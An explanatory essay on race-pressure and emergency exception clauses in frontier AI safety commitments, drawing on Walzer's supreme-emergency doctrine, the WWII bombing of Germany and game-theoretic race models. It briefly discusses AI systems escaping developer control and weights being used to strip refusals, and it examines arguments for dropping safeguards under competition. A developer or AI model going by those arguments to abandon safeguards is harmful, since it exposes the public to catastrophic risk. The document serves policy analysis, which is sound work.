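# Emergency and race-pressure exceptions in AI safety commitments

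## What an exception clause is and how to read one

An exception clause in an AI safety commitment lets a developer loosen or drop a safeguard it has promised to keep. The usual grounds are that a competitor is moving ahead without the same safeguards, or that an emergency has made keeping the promise more dangerous than breaking it.

Suppose a company has promised not to release any model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon until it can reliably stop users from getting that help. In March, it finds that its newest model has this ability, and the safeguards won't be ready until September. In April, a rival announces that it will release a comparable model within weeks, without waiting for safeguards of its own. The company can keep waiting and lose customers while the same dangerous help is on sale elsewhere, or it can release its model too. Whether it can do so without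 breaking its promise depends on whether the promise includes an exception and exactly how that exception is worded.

### If-then commitments and safety frameworks

The promise in this example is an if-then commitment: if an AI system reaches a stated capability, then stated safeguards will be in place, or development or release will wait. A detailed early account comes from Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, who had worked on the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. (Karnofsky disclosed that he is married to the president of Anthropic, one of the companies whose policies he discussed.)

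Karnofsky's worked example is close to the case above. The "if" is a model whose advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance, say above 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. The "then" has two parts. The developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined person from getting the advice. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, where terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain them, because anyone who has the weights can remove the model's refusals. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model, or even store it. Since tests of dangerous abilities are imprecise, he suggests a buffer, so that the safeguards are required when a model comes near the threshold.

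That line is a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which a company's policy calls for stronger safeguards. The policy is called a frontier safety framework, and it is the company's published plan for managing severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that act autonomously. They differ in where they set the thresholds and in what happens when a model reaches them.

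Governments turned this scattered practice into a common promise on 21 May 2024, when the UK Government published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, which it had agreed with South Korea and sixteen companies. In the text, reproduced by the policy archive AGORA, each company agreed to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. "In the extreme", if no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The text has no exception for pressure from competitors or for emergencies. It lets the companies' approaches "evolve in the future" if they publish the changes and their reasons.

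*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) counts twelve developers that have now published a framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the twelve in December 2025 and found that only nine had conditions for halting a deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. The frameworks are no longer purely voluntary. California requires large developers to write, publish and comply with one, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports that New York and Illinois have taken up similar approaches.

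### Absolute and marginal risk

Much of the argument over exceptions depends on whether a company measures its model's absolute risk or its marginal risk. Absolute risk is the total risk the model poses. Marginal risk is the risk it adds to what other available systems already pose.

Suppose the company's model, released with weak safeguards into a world with nothing like it, would create a 2% chance each year of a catastrophic attack, and a rival's model that creates the same 2% chance is already on sale. Most of the people who would misuse the company's model can already misuse the rival's, so a second release raises the total only from 2% to 2.2%. The company's model still has an absolute risk of 2%, but its marginal risk is 0.2 percentage points. A rule that forbids any model with an absolute risk above 1% would block the release, while a rule that forbids adding more than 0.3 points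 would permit it.

There is a decent case for the marginal measure, because cyberattacks happened before AI models could help with them and a company can only answer for the increase. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from an AI governance research organisation, calls the approach generally sensible. The problem is choosing the baseline, which could be unaided humans, the state of the world at some past date, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's current model. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons uses a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021, but a baseline set by a competitor's current model changes over time and allows more risk whenever a competitor is careless.

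In the example, if five companies in turn each add 0.2 points to the rival's 2%, the total reaches 3%, though none of the five has broken the 0.3-point rule. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes this as a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which absolute risk climbs across the industry without anyone detecting it. The problem gets worse if companies count systems that rivals have not yet released. If the company and its rival each assume that the other will go ahead, each calculates a marginal risk of 0.2 points and both release, bringing the total to 2.2% when it would have been zero if both had waited. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that each company might behave recklessly in part because it expects its competitors to.

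The small marginal figure also depends on overlap between the two dangers. Overlap is plausible for misuse, where an attacker needs only one helpful model, but much less plausible for a system that might escape its own developer's control. If two such systems each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined chance is 1 − 0.98², or 3.96%. The second adds almost as much risk as the first, so the rival's recklessness excuses very little. Independence is too strong an assumption, as a commenter noted in the forum discussion *marginal risk is bs*, because different projects use similar technology. The second system adds less risk to the extent that both would fail in the same circumstances, but nobody knows how large that overlap is.

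### Why anyone would write an exception

Karnofsky's own reason for an exception was that he thought it extremely hard to bind every developer to any set of safeguards, and feared that binding only some would put the responsible ones at a disadvantage in a high-stakes race. As a partial remedy, he suggested that early voluntary commitments contain an "escape clause". His sample wording lets a company stop keeping its commitments if someone who does not keep them "is close to building more capable models than ours". He regarded the clause as a stopgap until regulation, and probably international coordination, could take over, and in 2024 he hoped that the situation it describes was not imminent.

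Karnofsky also reprinted a more demanding version by METR. It lets a company continue development only if the company has strong reason to think that other developers are going ahead with comparably dangerous models and has exhausted other ways of reducing the risk. The company would meanwhile work with governments on immediate limits for every developer, itself included, and seek the US government's input. It would also tell its employees, its board and state authorities that its work was no longer safe and that it should answer for the decision to proceed. Karnofsky's sample requires only the prospect of being overtaken, while METR's requires danger from the rivals' models and would make a company that used it admit to being in what METR called a "dire situation".

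The case for having some exception is that a promise without one may not last. Once the rival's model is on sale, the company loses more by waiting and prevents less harm, since the dangerous help is already available. Executives who made the promise in calmer times will be under pressure from investors and staff to drop it, and if they do, nothing in the text limits what the company does next. Outsiders who foresee this will trust the promise less from the start. An exception with limits might at least keep part of the promise in force.

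A wide exception, by contrast, may release a company from its promise whenever a competitor is close behind, ahead, or rumoured to be. At the frontier there is nearly always such a competitor, so the promise would hold only when nobody is competing, which is when it is easiest to keep. One company's use of an exception can also lead to another's, because competitors can cite a release made under relaxed safeguards as grounds for relaxing their own. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar effect on the thresholds themselves, where companies face pressure to match a competitor that adopts weaker or less verifiable trigger conditions.

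### Seven questions to put to a clause

The details of an exception determine how broad it is, and readers can find them by asking the same seven questions about a company policy, a treaty or a statute.

1. What triggers the exception?
2. Who decides that the trigger has occurred?
3. On what evidence?
4. Whom must the party using it tell, and when?
5. How much may it relax?
6. What remaining floor of safeguards still binds?
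7. When does the original commitment return?

Suppose that the company in the opening example had included this invented clause in its framework:

> If the company concludes that a competitor has released, or is about to release, a model of comparable capability without comparable safeguards, it may adjust the safeguards in this policy as it considers appropriate. It will describe any adjustment in its next risk report.

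A competitor's release, or the prospect of one, triggers the exception, so the April announcement may be enough. Whether the exception applies also depends heavily on the word "comparable", which is not defined. A model that matches the company's at writing software may be useless for making weapons, and the clause leaves open which comparison counts.

The clause is self-judging because the company that benefits from it is also the only judge of whether its conditions are met. The clause also does not specify who inside the company decides, and a decision by a chief executive alone is different from one by a board that has heard from the safety staff. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the fuller frameworks from five leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) sometimes lack clear decision authority.

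The clause sets no standard of evidence, so a press release or a rumour would be enough. Rivals have reasons to exaggerate how soon a product is coming, and a model that is "about to" appear in April may appear in November or never. Requiring tests of a model that is already on sale would remove most of this problem, but the company would have to wait until the rival had released its model.

The company must tell the public about the change, but only in its next report, and no regulator learns of it earlier. If the company reports twice a year and its last report came out in March, readers learn of the change in September, when the safeguards would have been ready anyway.

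"As it considers appropriate" sets no limit on how much the company may relax its safeguards. It could remove one filter or all of them, and end up with less protection than the rival. The clause also has no remaining floor, meaning safeguards that still bind after a company has used the exception. It could easily include one, such as a requirement to keep the model's weights secure. A rival that offers weapons advice through its own servers gives the company an argument for looser filters, but hardly one for weaker security around its weights, since a thief could use stolen weights with no filter at all.

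Last, the clause has no expiry date. If the rival withdraws its model in June, the company may keep its looser safeguards indefinitely. If the clause expired on a set date and any extension needed a new decision, someone would have to look at the facts again.

### Kinds of exception

The invented clause is a competitor exception, which loosens or cancels a safety commitment because of what rivals do or are expected to do. Some companies have real ones. GovAI describes provisions that let a company lower its safeguards if a competitor has released a similarly capable model with weaker safeguards. A marginal-risk test, which measures how much risk a model adds beyond competitors' models, can have the same effect without an exception clause. A rival's release raises the baseline, so the company's model no longer counts as adding much risk and the company stays within its rule.

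An emergency exception loosens a commitment because of an extreme danger, whether or not a rival causes it. A fast-moving epidemic might qualify if an unreleased model could help design a vaccine but had failed a safety threshold. A rival's reckless project might also qualify if the danger were grave enough, but losing market share would not. The philosophical precursor to this kind of exception is Michael Walzer's idea of supreme emergency, a danger so close and terrible that it may excuse breaking a basic rule of war.

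Treaties also use two other kinds of exception clause. A matching clause lets a member exceed a limit to match another power's build-up, so the size of that build-up suggests how far the member may go. Naval treaties of the 1930s had such terms, known as escalator clauses. A withdrawal clause lets a member leave the treaty after giving notice, usually with reasons. No limits apply to the member once it leaves, but the notice period gives the others time to respond.

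A company can also replace its old policy with a new one, which requires no exception. None of the seven questions then has an answer, because the company has changed its promise and never claims to be departing from it. The Seoul text permits this if the company explains itself publicly, and it happens often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023.

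To measure the effect of such revisions, Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. A reader of the company's own account of the revision could not have identified 64% of the material changes by a strict standard, or 30% by a lenient one. By the strict standard, readers could not have identified 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. An AI model did the first round of coding and no second person coded the texts independently, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. The count also gives a dropped reporting detail the same weight as a dropped promise to halt. Zhu coded the changes but not the motives, so some weakenings may be sensible corrections to early drafts, and others may be unwritten competitor exceptions.

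## The moral argument: when supreme emergency excuses breaking a rule

Besides making practical arguments, people who defend an exception for races or emergencies often claim that keeping the rule would be morally wrong because someone much worse would win. Philosophers of war have debated that claim for decades, mostly through the British bombing of German cities in the Second World War. The debate starts from chapter 16 of Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977).

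The rule in that case forbids armies to attack civilians deliberately. Walzer, an American political philosopher, argues that civilians have done nothing to lose their right to life, so a general may not kill them just because the expected benefits seem to outweigh the harm. But he concludes that, on rare occasions, a country about to lose to an enemy like Nazi Germany may attack civilians deliberately, though the killing is still a crime.

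### Walzer's conditions

Walzer first rejects a looser argument. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin predicted that no treaty against bombing would hold in wartime, because a man with his back to the wall will use any weapon he has, whatever he has promised. Walzer replies that people don't always behave this way, and that we often think they have a duty to accept the risk. Military defeat also doesn't always mean death. A defeated country may lose a province or pay an indemnity, or millions of people may be murdered, and Baldwin does not distinguish between these outcomes.

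Walzer therefore requires a danger to be both imminent and "of an unusual and horrifying kind". This excludes both a border dispute that will be lost tomorrow and a monstrous threat that may arrive in twenty years. He warns that people at war tend to judge by imminence alone, because they rarely agree on how serious a danger is.

Walzer uses Nazism as his standard for how grave a threat must be. He is less sure about a threat to one nation alone, but decides "not without hesitation and worry" that the threatened enslavement or extermination of a single people would be enough. He admits that he can't fully explain why a nation may kill innocent people to save itself when a person under attack may not. His best answer is that we can live in a world where individuals are sometimes murdered, but not in one where whole peoples are massacred.

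Leaders also may not break the rule while they have other ways of fighting and winning. Since no leader can be certain that none remain, Walzer describes the decision as a wager of a "determinate crime" against an "immeasurable evil". Before deciding, the leader must study the case closely, take the best advice available and look for alternatives, and his sense of the danger must not be "hysterical or self-serving". Walzer does not say how likely the crime must be to work, and he doubts that anyone could calculate it.

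Walzer's last condition concerns what happens afterwards. The victims keep their rights throughout, and the leader who overrides those rights is guilty of doing so. Walzer doesn't excuse the leader by supposing that German civilians had forfeited their rights under Hitler, and he thinks Britain's leaders were right to withhold honours from Arthur Harris, who ran the bombing campaign. METR's version of the escape clause contains a trace of the same idea, since it requires an admission from the company.

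### The bombing of German cities

In June 1940 British orders still required bomber crews to identify a target and aim at it. That November, after a German raid on Coventry, Bomber Command told them to aim at the centre of a city. By early 1942 it had ruled out dockyards and aircraft factories as aiming points and was telling crews to aim at built-up areas. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, thought the bombers could make a third of the German population homeless by 1943.

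Walzer thinks the early part of this campaign may have been excusable. From the fall of France in the summer of 1940 until the summer of 1942, Hitler's armies were winning nearly everywhere, and Britain could attack Germany itself only with bombers, which could not hit anything much smaller than a city. For the Butt Report of August 1941, a civil servant, David Bensusan-Butt, checked the crews' claims against 633 photographs taken from their aircraft. As War on the Rocks recounts in *(W)Archives*, he found that of the aircraft recorded as attacking their target, "only one in three got within five miles" (an area of nearly 80 square miles). Over the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, it was one in ten. According to Walzer, about a third of the planes never attacked their target, so only about two in nine of those sent out bombed within five miles of it.

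Butt's figures support Walzer's case in one way, because they show that Britain could not have bombed factories precisely instead. But they also make the wager look worse, since a force that can't find its targets is unlikely to win a war. According to War on the Rocks, British planners did not really know what damaging German morale meant or how it would bring victory, and they overlooked signs that German raids had strengthened morale in Britain. Times Higher Education's review of *The Bombing War* reports the historian Richard Overy's judgement that Bomber Command's outstanding characteristic into 1942 was its ineffectiveness. Some of this was clear at the time, and a leader who took the best advice available would have found his advisers divided. Patrick Blackett, the navy's chief scientist, thought Cherwell's estimate of the likely damage was 600 percent too high, and Henry Tizard, another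 scientific adviser, argued that a far smaller offensive would tie down the same German defences.

By the summer of 1942 the Soviet Union and the United States were both in the war, and Walzer considers the emergency over. He quotes Churchill writing in July 1942 that Britain had planned to win by bombing when it was fighting alone, and that Soviet and American strength had since opened other possibilities. Churchill continued the raids anyway. Harris and others now argued that bombing cities would end the war sooner and save lives overall. Walzer holds that this could not justify the raids even if it were true, because the question had become how soon Britain would win and with what losses.

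Nearly all of the killing came in this later period. German records show 11,228 deaths from bombing between 1940 and the end of 1942, while a recent estimate for the whole war, based on archives, is about 353,000. Even if all of 1942 counts as part of the emergency, only about 3% of the deaths fell within it. The tonnage follows the same pattern. According to *Der Bombenkrieg 1940 bis 1945*, a chart from bpb, Germany's federal agency for civic education, the Allies dropped about 80,000 tonnes on Germany by the end of 1942 and 1.27 million tonnes after that. The attack on Dresden killed around 25,000 people in February 1945, when the war was virtually won. (Walzer's figure of 100,000 is out of date.)

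So the policy caused about thirty deaths that Walzer's argument could not excuse for each one that it might. An expiry date might not have prevented these deaths, because much of the increase came from larger air forces and American participation. But Britain never had to decide again when the grounds for its first decision disappeared.

Supreme emergency is also weak on several of the seven questions that apply to any exception clause. Walzer sets a strict trigger and a fairly strict standard of evidence, but he leaves the decision to the leader who wants to break the rule. He requires no disclosure, and as late as 1944 most Britons told pollsters they thought the raids aimed only at military targets. The leader may do whatever is necessary, which leaves very few acts forbidden. The rule should apply again when the danger recedes, but Walzer gives nobody the job of declaring that the emergency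 is over.

Churchill called Britain's position a "supreme emergency" in 1939, when he wanted to mine the waters of neutral Norway and cut off Germany's iron ore. Walzer calls this "rhetorical heightening", because the Allied armies had not yet fought a battle and Churchill was hoping for a quick victory. Britain laid the mines on 8 April 1940. Germany invaded Norway the next day and kept its ore supply for the rest of the war. Drafters still use similar wording. Arms-control treaties refer to a country's "supreme interests", and Anthropic's 2023 policy referred to an "extreme emergency".

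### Critics and defenders

The philosopher Brian Orend thinks supreme emergency can excuse an act but never justify it. He imagines a man who grabs a bystander as a human shield against a murderer. The man does something terribly wrong, but we may forgive him because he acted out of mortal terror. Orend thinks a country facing destruction is in the same position. Primoratz (2011), in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, replies that governments don't decide this way. Committees discussed the bombing of Germany at length and would have sent out anyone behaving like a terrified animal. A company that uses an exception after a board meeting and a legal review has no better claim to have acted under duress than those governments.

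Primoratz keeps Walzer's structure but makes it much stricter. He finds several thresholds in Walzer's writing, from a threat to morality itself down to a threat to a community's "survival and freedom", which could mean no more than a state losing its independence. In his own view, only the extermination of a people or its violent expulsion from its land counts as a "moral disaster". Enslavement is not enough, because people who survive it can hope to be free again. He also rejects the wager, requiring anyone who plans to kill innocent people to have very strong reasons to believe that it will work and that nothing else will. By this standard, he condemns even the early bombing of Germany.

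Others reject the exception entirely. C.A.J. Coady points out that Walzer has no good reason to reserve supreme emergency for states. If a state may use it, a rebel movement fighting for a threatened people could too, and Coady asks, "why not allow that the exemption can apply to huge corporations", since so many livelihoods depend on them? He means this as a reason to reject the exemption for everyone. Stephen Nathanson reaches the same conclusion because the test is vague. He argues that many Americans would have called the period after the attacks of 11 September 2001 a supreme emergency, and that the attackers' supporters would have claimed one too, because they saw Western culture as a threat to everything decent in their lives. Primoratz, who reports both arguments, answers that people can misuse any moral rule, and that the risk of misuse is a poor reason to tell a people facing extermination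 that it may not save itself.

Bellamy (2004), in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, also rejects the exception, and his historical objection carries over best to AI. He argues that Britain's air force had itself created the apparent choice in 1940 between bombing cities and doing nothing. Hugh Trenchard, its first head, had spent two decades preparing it to attack industrial and civilian centres. Another officer, John Slessor, had argued in the early 1930s for hitting an enemy army's supply lines and supporting troops on the ground, which American aircraft later did very effectively before D-Day. If Slessor had been in charge, Britain would have had more options in 1940. An organisation may honestly report in a crisis that it has no alternative when the reason is that it never prepared one.

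Walzer also has defenders. Bellamy notes that John Rawls used the idea to condemn the atomic bombing of Japan, so someone can accept the exception and still reject some claims to it. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"*, calls Walzer's version "tightly cabined" and consistent with the rest of his thought, including his doubts that abstract philosophy can answer urgent political questions. Coleman (2015), in *Even Dirtier Hands in War*, thinks no special doctrine is needed. He treats supreme emergency as one more case in which someone violates the rights of people he owes only a general duty in order to protect people he owes a specific one.

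All of these cases involve an enemy. In *Supreme Emergencies Without the Bad Guys* (2009), Per Sandin considered emergencies without one. An epidemic can be a close and terrible danger with nobody behind it, and so can an AI system that its developer no longer controls. Walzer's two tests don't strictly require an aggressor, though much of his case for breaking the rule rests on the evil of the Nazis.

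Waldron (2020), in *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, considers whether an enemy could use the argument too, and whether the stakes have to be a whole civilisation or only one society. He also reads Walzer as thinking about what happens when the conditions that make ordinary restraint workable have broken down, not as proposing to change the laws of war. That is a more modest point than many critics assume Walzer is making. If Waldron is right, Walzer gives little support to exception clauses as such. A leader who breaks a rule in a supreme emergency has done wrong and has to answer for it, while a company that uses a clause it wrote in advance has, on paper, kept its promise.

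### The argument for racing

The best-known version of the argument for AI comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* reportedly influenced policymakers in Washington. He wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would give whoever had it a decisive economic and military advantage, that China was still in contention, and that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, quote this passage as the essence of the view they oppose. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match the most competent humans at every kind of mental work.)

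Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum break the case for racing into four assumptions: someone can build AGI soon, controlling it would let a country dominate all the others, a country's security depends on who gets that power, and a rival is racing or is likely to. Together, these make a case based on national self-interest. The moral case also assumes that a victory for one's own side would be much better for the world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mostly address self-interest, though they think their objections defeat the moral case as well. They do not apply Walzer's tests to racing, and Walzer wrote about armies, so the comparison extends both arguments.

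The argument is strongest on the gravity of the threat. The usual fear is that an authoritarian state would use AGI to end free elections and establish totalitarian control around the world. That would meet Walzer's standard. It would seem to fail Primoratz's, because he excludes enslavement on the ground that its victims can hope for freedom. But that reason would not apply if advanced AI made a dictatorship permanent, which many people who fear this outcome think it could. Most corporate versions of the argument are far weaker. Losing customers to a rival in the same country does not take away anyone's freedom. A company would need to show that the rival's model is likely to cause a catastrophe, and that releasing a second risky model would make this less likely.

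The closeness of the danger is harder to establish. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". AI may be advancing very fast even if no hostile power is about to win control of the world. They also report doubts that the first country to reach superintelligence would gain a lasting advantage. Spies might soon steal its secrets, and the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a rival's nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence.

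Advocates of racing can reasonably reply that if AI systems start to improve AI research, a small lead could become decisive within months, and a country that waited until the danger was plainly imminent would have waited too long. Walzer's test suits a war in which people can see armies advancing, but a danger that stays hidden until it is too late may justify acting earlier. However, if fear of a future breakthrough is enough to justify breaking a rule, a government can break it at almost any time. Churchill's plan for Norway had the same problem. A compromise would be to tie the exception to particular evidence, such as tests showing that a rival's AI systems already do most of its research.

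Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be warranted if the opponent is certain to race, but they doubt that this is certain and think that one side's behaviour affects the other's. Cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, could offer most of the benefits of racing with much less risk. A government that has not seriously tried cooperation has a weak case for calling racing its last resort. Before a company could call racing its last resort, it would have to ask the government to restrain every developer, as METR's version of the escape clause requires.

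The supreme emergency argument has a further problem if racing helps to cause the danger. Walzer makes a similar point about the American decision to use the atomic bomb. Truman's officials argued that without it the war would go on and kill even more people. Walzer answers that the United States would have done much of this killing itself, since it was already firebombing Japanese cities and insisting on unconditional surrender. Britain's claim was that unless it bombed cities, the Nazis would do something terrible, while the American claim came down to "if we don't do x, we will do y". A country that speeds up, provokes its rival into speeding up and then cites the rival's speed as an emergency has partly created that emergency. How much of it the country created depends on what the rival would have done anyway.

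Racing might also fail. At most one country can win, as Rendall and his co-authors point out, and it may not be the one that dropped its safeguards. The winner might then lose control of its own system. Suppose that holding back leaves a 20% chance of permanent dictatorship and a 5% chance that some developer loses control, and that the two can't both happen. If racing cuts the chance of dictatorship to 10% but raises the chance of losing control to 20%, the total chance of disaster rises from 25% to 30%. If the chance of losing control rises only to 10%, the total falls to 20% and racing looks worthwhile. These numbers are invented, and nobody has reliable ones, but anyone who claims that racing would make the world safer must assume that it lowers the risk of dictatorship by more than it raises the risk of losing control.

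Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the main reason to expect that building capable models quickly would do little harm to safety. Researchers may need very capable models to learn how to control them, and such models could do some of the research, so slowing AI development would slow safety work too. This is a respectable argument for building capable models quickly, but it doesn't justify releasing them without filters or storing their weights where thieves could reach them.

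Both sides in a war can also use the argument, and an exemption that anyone can claim is dangerous. Bellamy notes that Serbs in the 1990s could have used Walzer's reasoning to defend their conduct in Bosnia and Kosovo, though he finds the claim implausible. One answer, in *How Just War Theory May Survive*, is that only a country already fighting a just war may use the exemption. This excludes the aggressor in principle, but each side usually believes its own cause is just.

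AI developers have a version of the same problem. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes "benevolent preemption", in which a developer believes that its rivals are less careful and concludes that the world will be safer if it goes first. If five companies each believe that they are the most careful, at least four of them are wrong, yet all five have a reason to hurry. The paper connects this to the "unilateralist's curse", in which several parties, each acting alone with good intentions, raise the danger for everyone. A company's sincere belief that it is the safest is therefore weak evidence that it should go first, unless outsiders who can compare the companies agree.

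### Risk without consent

Walzer's conditions may seem too strict for a developer that drops its safeguards, since it does not intend to kill anyone. The usual wartime rule for unintended harm is looser. It allows an army to attack a military target knowing that some civilians will probably die, if the harm is proportionate to the gain. Walzer adds that soldiers must take steps to protect those civilians, even at some risk to themselves. Applied to AI, this would allow a company to run some risk in a good cause, but would require it to make sacrifices to keep the risk down.

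But the number of people exposed is much larger than in most military decisions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call an AI risk catastrophic if it threatens at least 100 million lives. Raising the chance of such an event by one percentage point would mean a million deaths on average, almost three times the toll of the bombing of Germany. Walzer has good reason to distrust this sort of arithmetic, but it suggests that even unintended harm can be too serious for a loose standard.

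Most of those people have no say in the decision. Coleman's account, in which a leader sacrifices strangers to protect his own people, does not fit the case well, because an AI system that escapes human control endangers both groups. People in countries that are not racing are in the weakest position, since they share the danger but can't vote out the leaders responsible. An advocate of racing can fairly reply that these people haven't consented to the rival's victory either, and that holding back also puts them at risk. So the lack of consent does not rule out racing, but it makes leaving the decision to the racer alone harder to justify. A government or an international body could at least speak for some of the people at risk.

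Moral argument can establish the conditions that must hold before a developer or a state could be excused for dropping its safeguards, and it can rule out some claims immediately, such as those based on lost revenue. It can't establish whether a rival is close to a breakthrough, whether that rival would slow down if others did, or whether racing would work. In Walzer's view, the scientists who urged President Roosevelt to build an atomic bomb had a sound moral reason, because Nazi Germany might build one first. In November 1944 the Allies discovered that German scientists had made little progress. The American programme continued anyway, and the United States dropped the bombs on Japan. Einstein later said that he "would never have lifted a finger" if he had known the Germans would fail.

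## What models of races and escape clauses show

Researchers can use game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, to work out what would follow from each way a rival might respond if a country or company held back. Neither game theory nor moral argument can show which response the rival would choose. Some researchers have modelled AI races, and others escape clauses in trade and currency agreements. None of the main models includes the kind of competitor exception that AI companies write into their safety commitments, so applying the models to one takes a few extra steps.

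### Two developers and a pause

In an example with illustrative numbers, two developers have each promised to pause unless the other races. Each gets 4 if both pause, 1 if both race, and 0 if it pauses while the other races. The kind of problem they face depends on what a developer gets for racing while the other pauses.

If racing alone pays 3, each developer wants to do whatever the other does. Let p be the probability that the rival pauses. Pausing is worth 4p on average, while racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, so pausing is best whenever p is at least 1/2. It is stable for both to pause and also stable for both to race, since in either case neither developer gains by switching alone. (Game theorists call such an outcome a Nash equilibrium.)

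If a developer gets 5 from racing alone, its expected payoff is 1 + 4p from racing and 4p from holding back, where p is the probability that its rival holds back. Racing is therefore better however trustworthy the rival is. In this prisoner's dilemma, both developers race and get 1 each, though both would prefer the 4 they would each get if both held back.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) asked which game two superpowers would play in pursuing superintelligence. In their model, a state that races accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe, and its choice depends mainly on how bad it thinks a catastrophe would be compared with the value of winning. Their "Preemption" world, where both states race, matches the version in which racing alone has a payoff of 5. If the states fear catastrophe more, they may move into a "Trust" world, which matches the version in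 which racing alone has a payoff of 3. With enough fear, both pause. The model also has a world in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

Roussel and his co-authors think this fear is growing, though their evidence is mostly open letters, official statements and opinion polls. They concede that the room for a moratorium "currently appears limited". Preemption is most likely when the two sides are nearly level, which is also when a developer is most likely to want its competitor exception.

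### Why close races are dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its system works. If it doesn't work, there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to every team. A team gets 1 for its own success and less for a rival's, depending on how hostile the teams are. At maximum hostility, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

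The formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster when hostility is at its maximum and each team's ability is a random number between 0 and 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's ability | 42% | 67% |

Less hostility between teams always lowers the risk. Halving it cuts the 42% risk in the table to 23%. Extra teams usually raise the risk, but they can lower it if teams know only their own ability and ability matters much more than cutting corners. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With half the maximum hostility and abilities between 0 and 5, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five.

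The effect of information is more surprising. A leader that knows its nearest rival is far behind can afford full precautions, but one that knows its rival is close will cut them until the rival has no reason to compete. At maximum hostility, a leader with an advantage of 0.1 keeps its safety level at only 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster. Each team behaves as though its policy contained a competitor exception with no floor. (More information isn't always worse. Where hostility is low and ability matters little, teams that know everyone's ability can be safer than teams that know only their own.)

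The teams in this model choose their safety levels once and can't make promises or respond to one another. The model is therefore a poor guide to whether developers who have made an agreement should share information, because they would need that information to check each other's compliance. Armstrong and colleagues themselves note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

### A pause backed by a threat to race

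*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) has the most useful recent model for this purpose. In it, two firms respond to each other and can change their speed of development at any time, from a full stop to a maximum. Safety research advances at its own fixed rate. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays within what safety research can handle, but beyond that limit both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's improves.

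Suppose safety research advances at half the firms' maximum speed, a firm's progress raises its own profits twice as fast as it lowers its rival's, and the rate of disaster is constant once a firm passes the safe limit. One period is the time a firm at full speed would take to multiply its profits about sevenfold if its rival stood still. If the disaster rate is below 0.5 per period, the firms can't sustain a permanent slowdown. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and "pacing" (keeping in step with safety research) are both stable, much like the example where racing alone pays 3. Above 1, pacing is still stable but permanent racing isn't, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never slows. If safety research advanced at 90% of maximum speed, the two cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

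At intermediate levels of danger, one strategy that keeps both firms pacing is for each to pace until either one races, and then to race forever. This works like a permanent competitor exception, and it sustains the agreement because a firm that promised to pace whatever its rival did would remove the rival's main reason to hold back. That is a better argument for a competitor exception than the usual complaint about unfairness, but it only supports exceptions triggered by something the rival has actually done.

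Pacing also requires each firm to learn of its rival's progress in time. AI companies have internal models that outsiders can't see, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a model and deploying it. This lets a firm build a lead before its rival notices. For some levels of danger, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could help rivals find out sooner by reporting progress before deployment.

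A pause may also become harder to keep over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a country that is six months behind the leader and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. Both countries pause, but the capacity of their computer chip stocks keeps doubling every six months. A country that secretly restarts can therefore advance faster the longer the pause has lasted. By month 24, the follower would need only 5.74 months to catch up.

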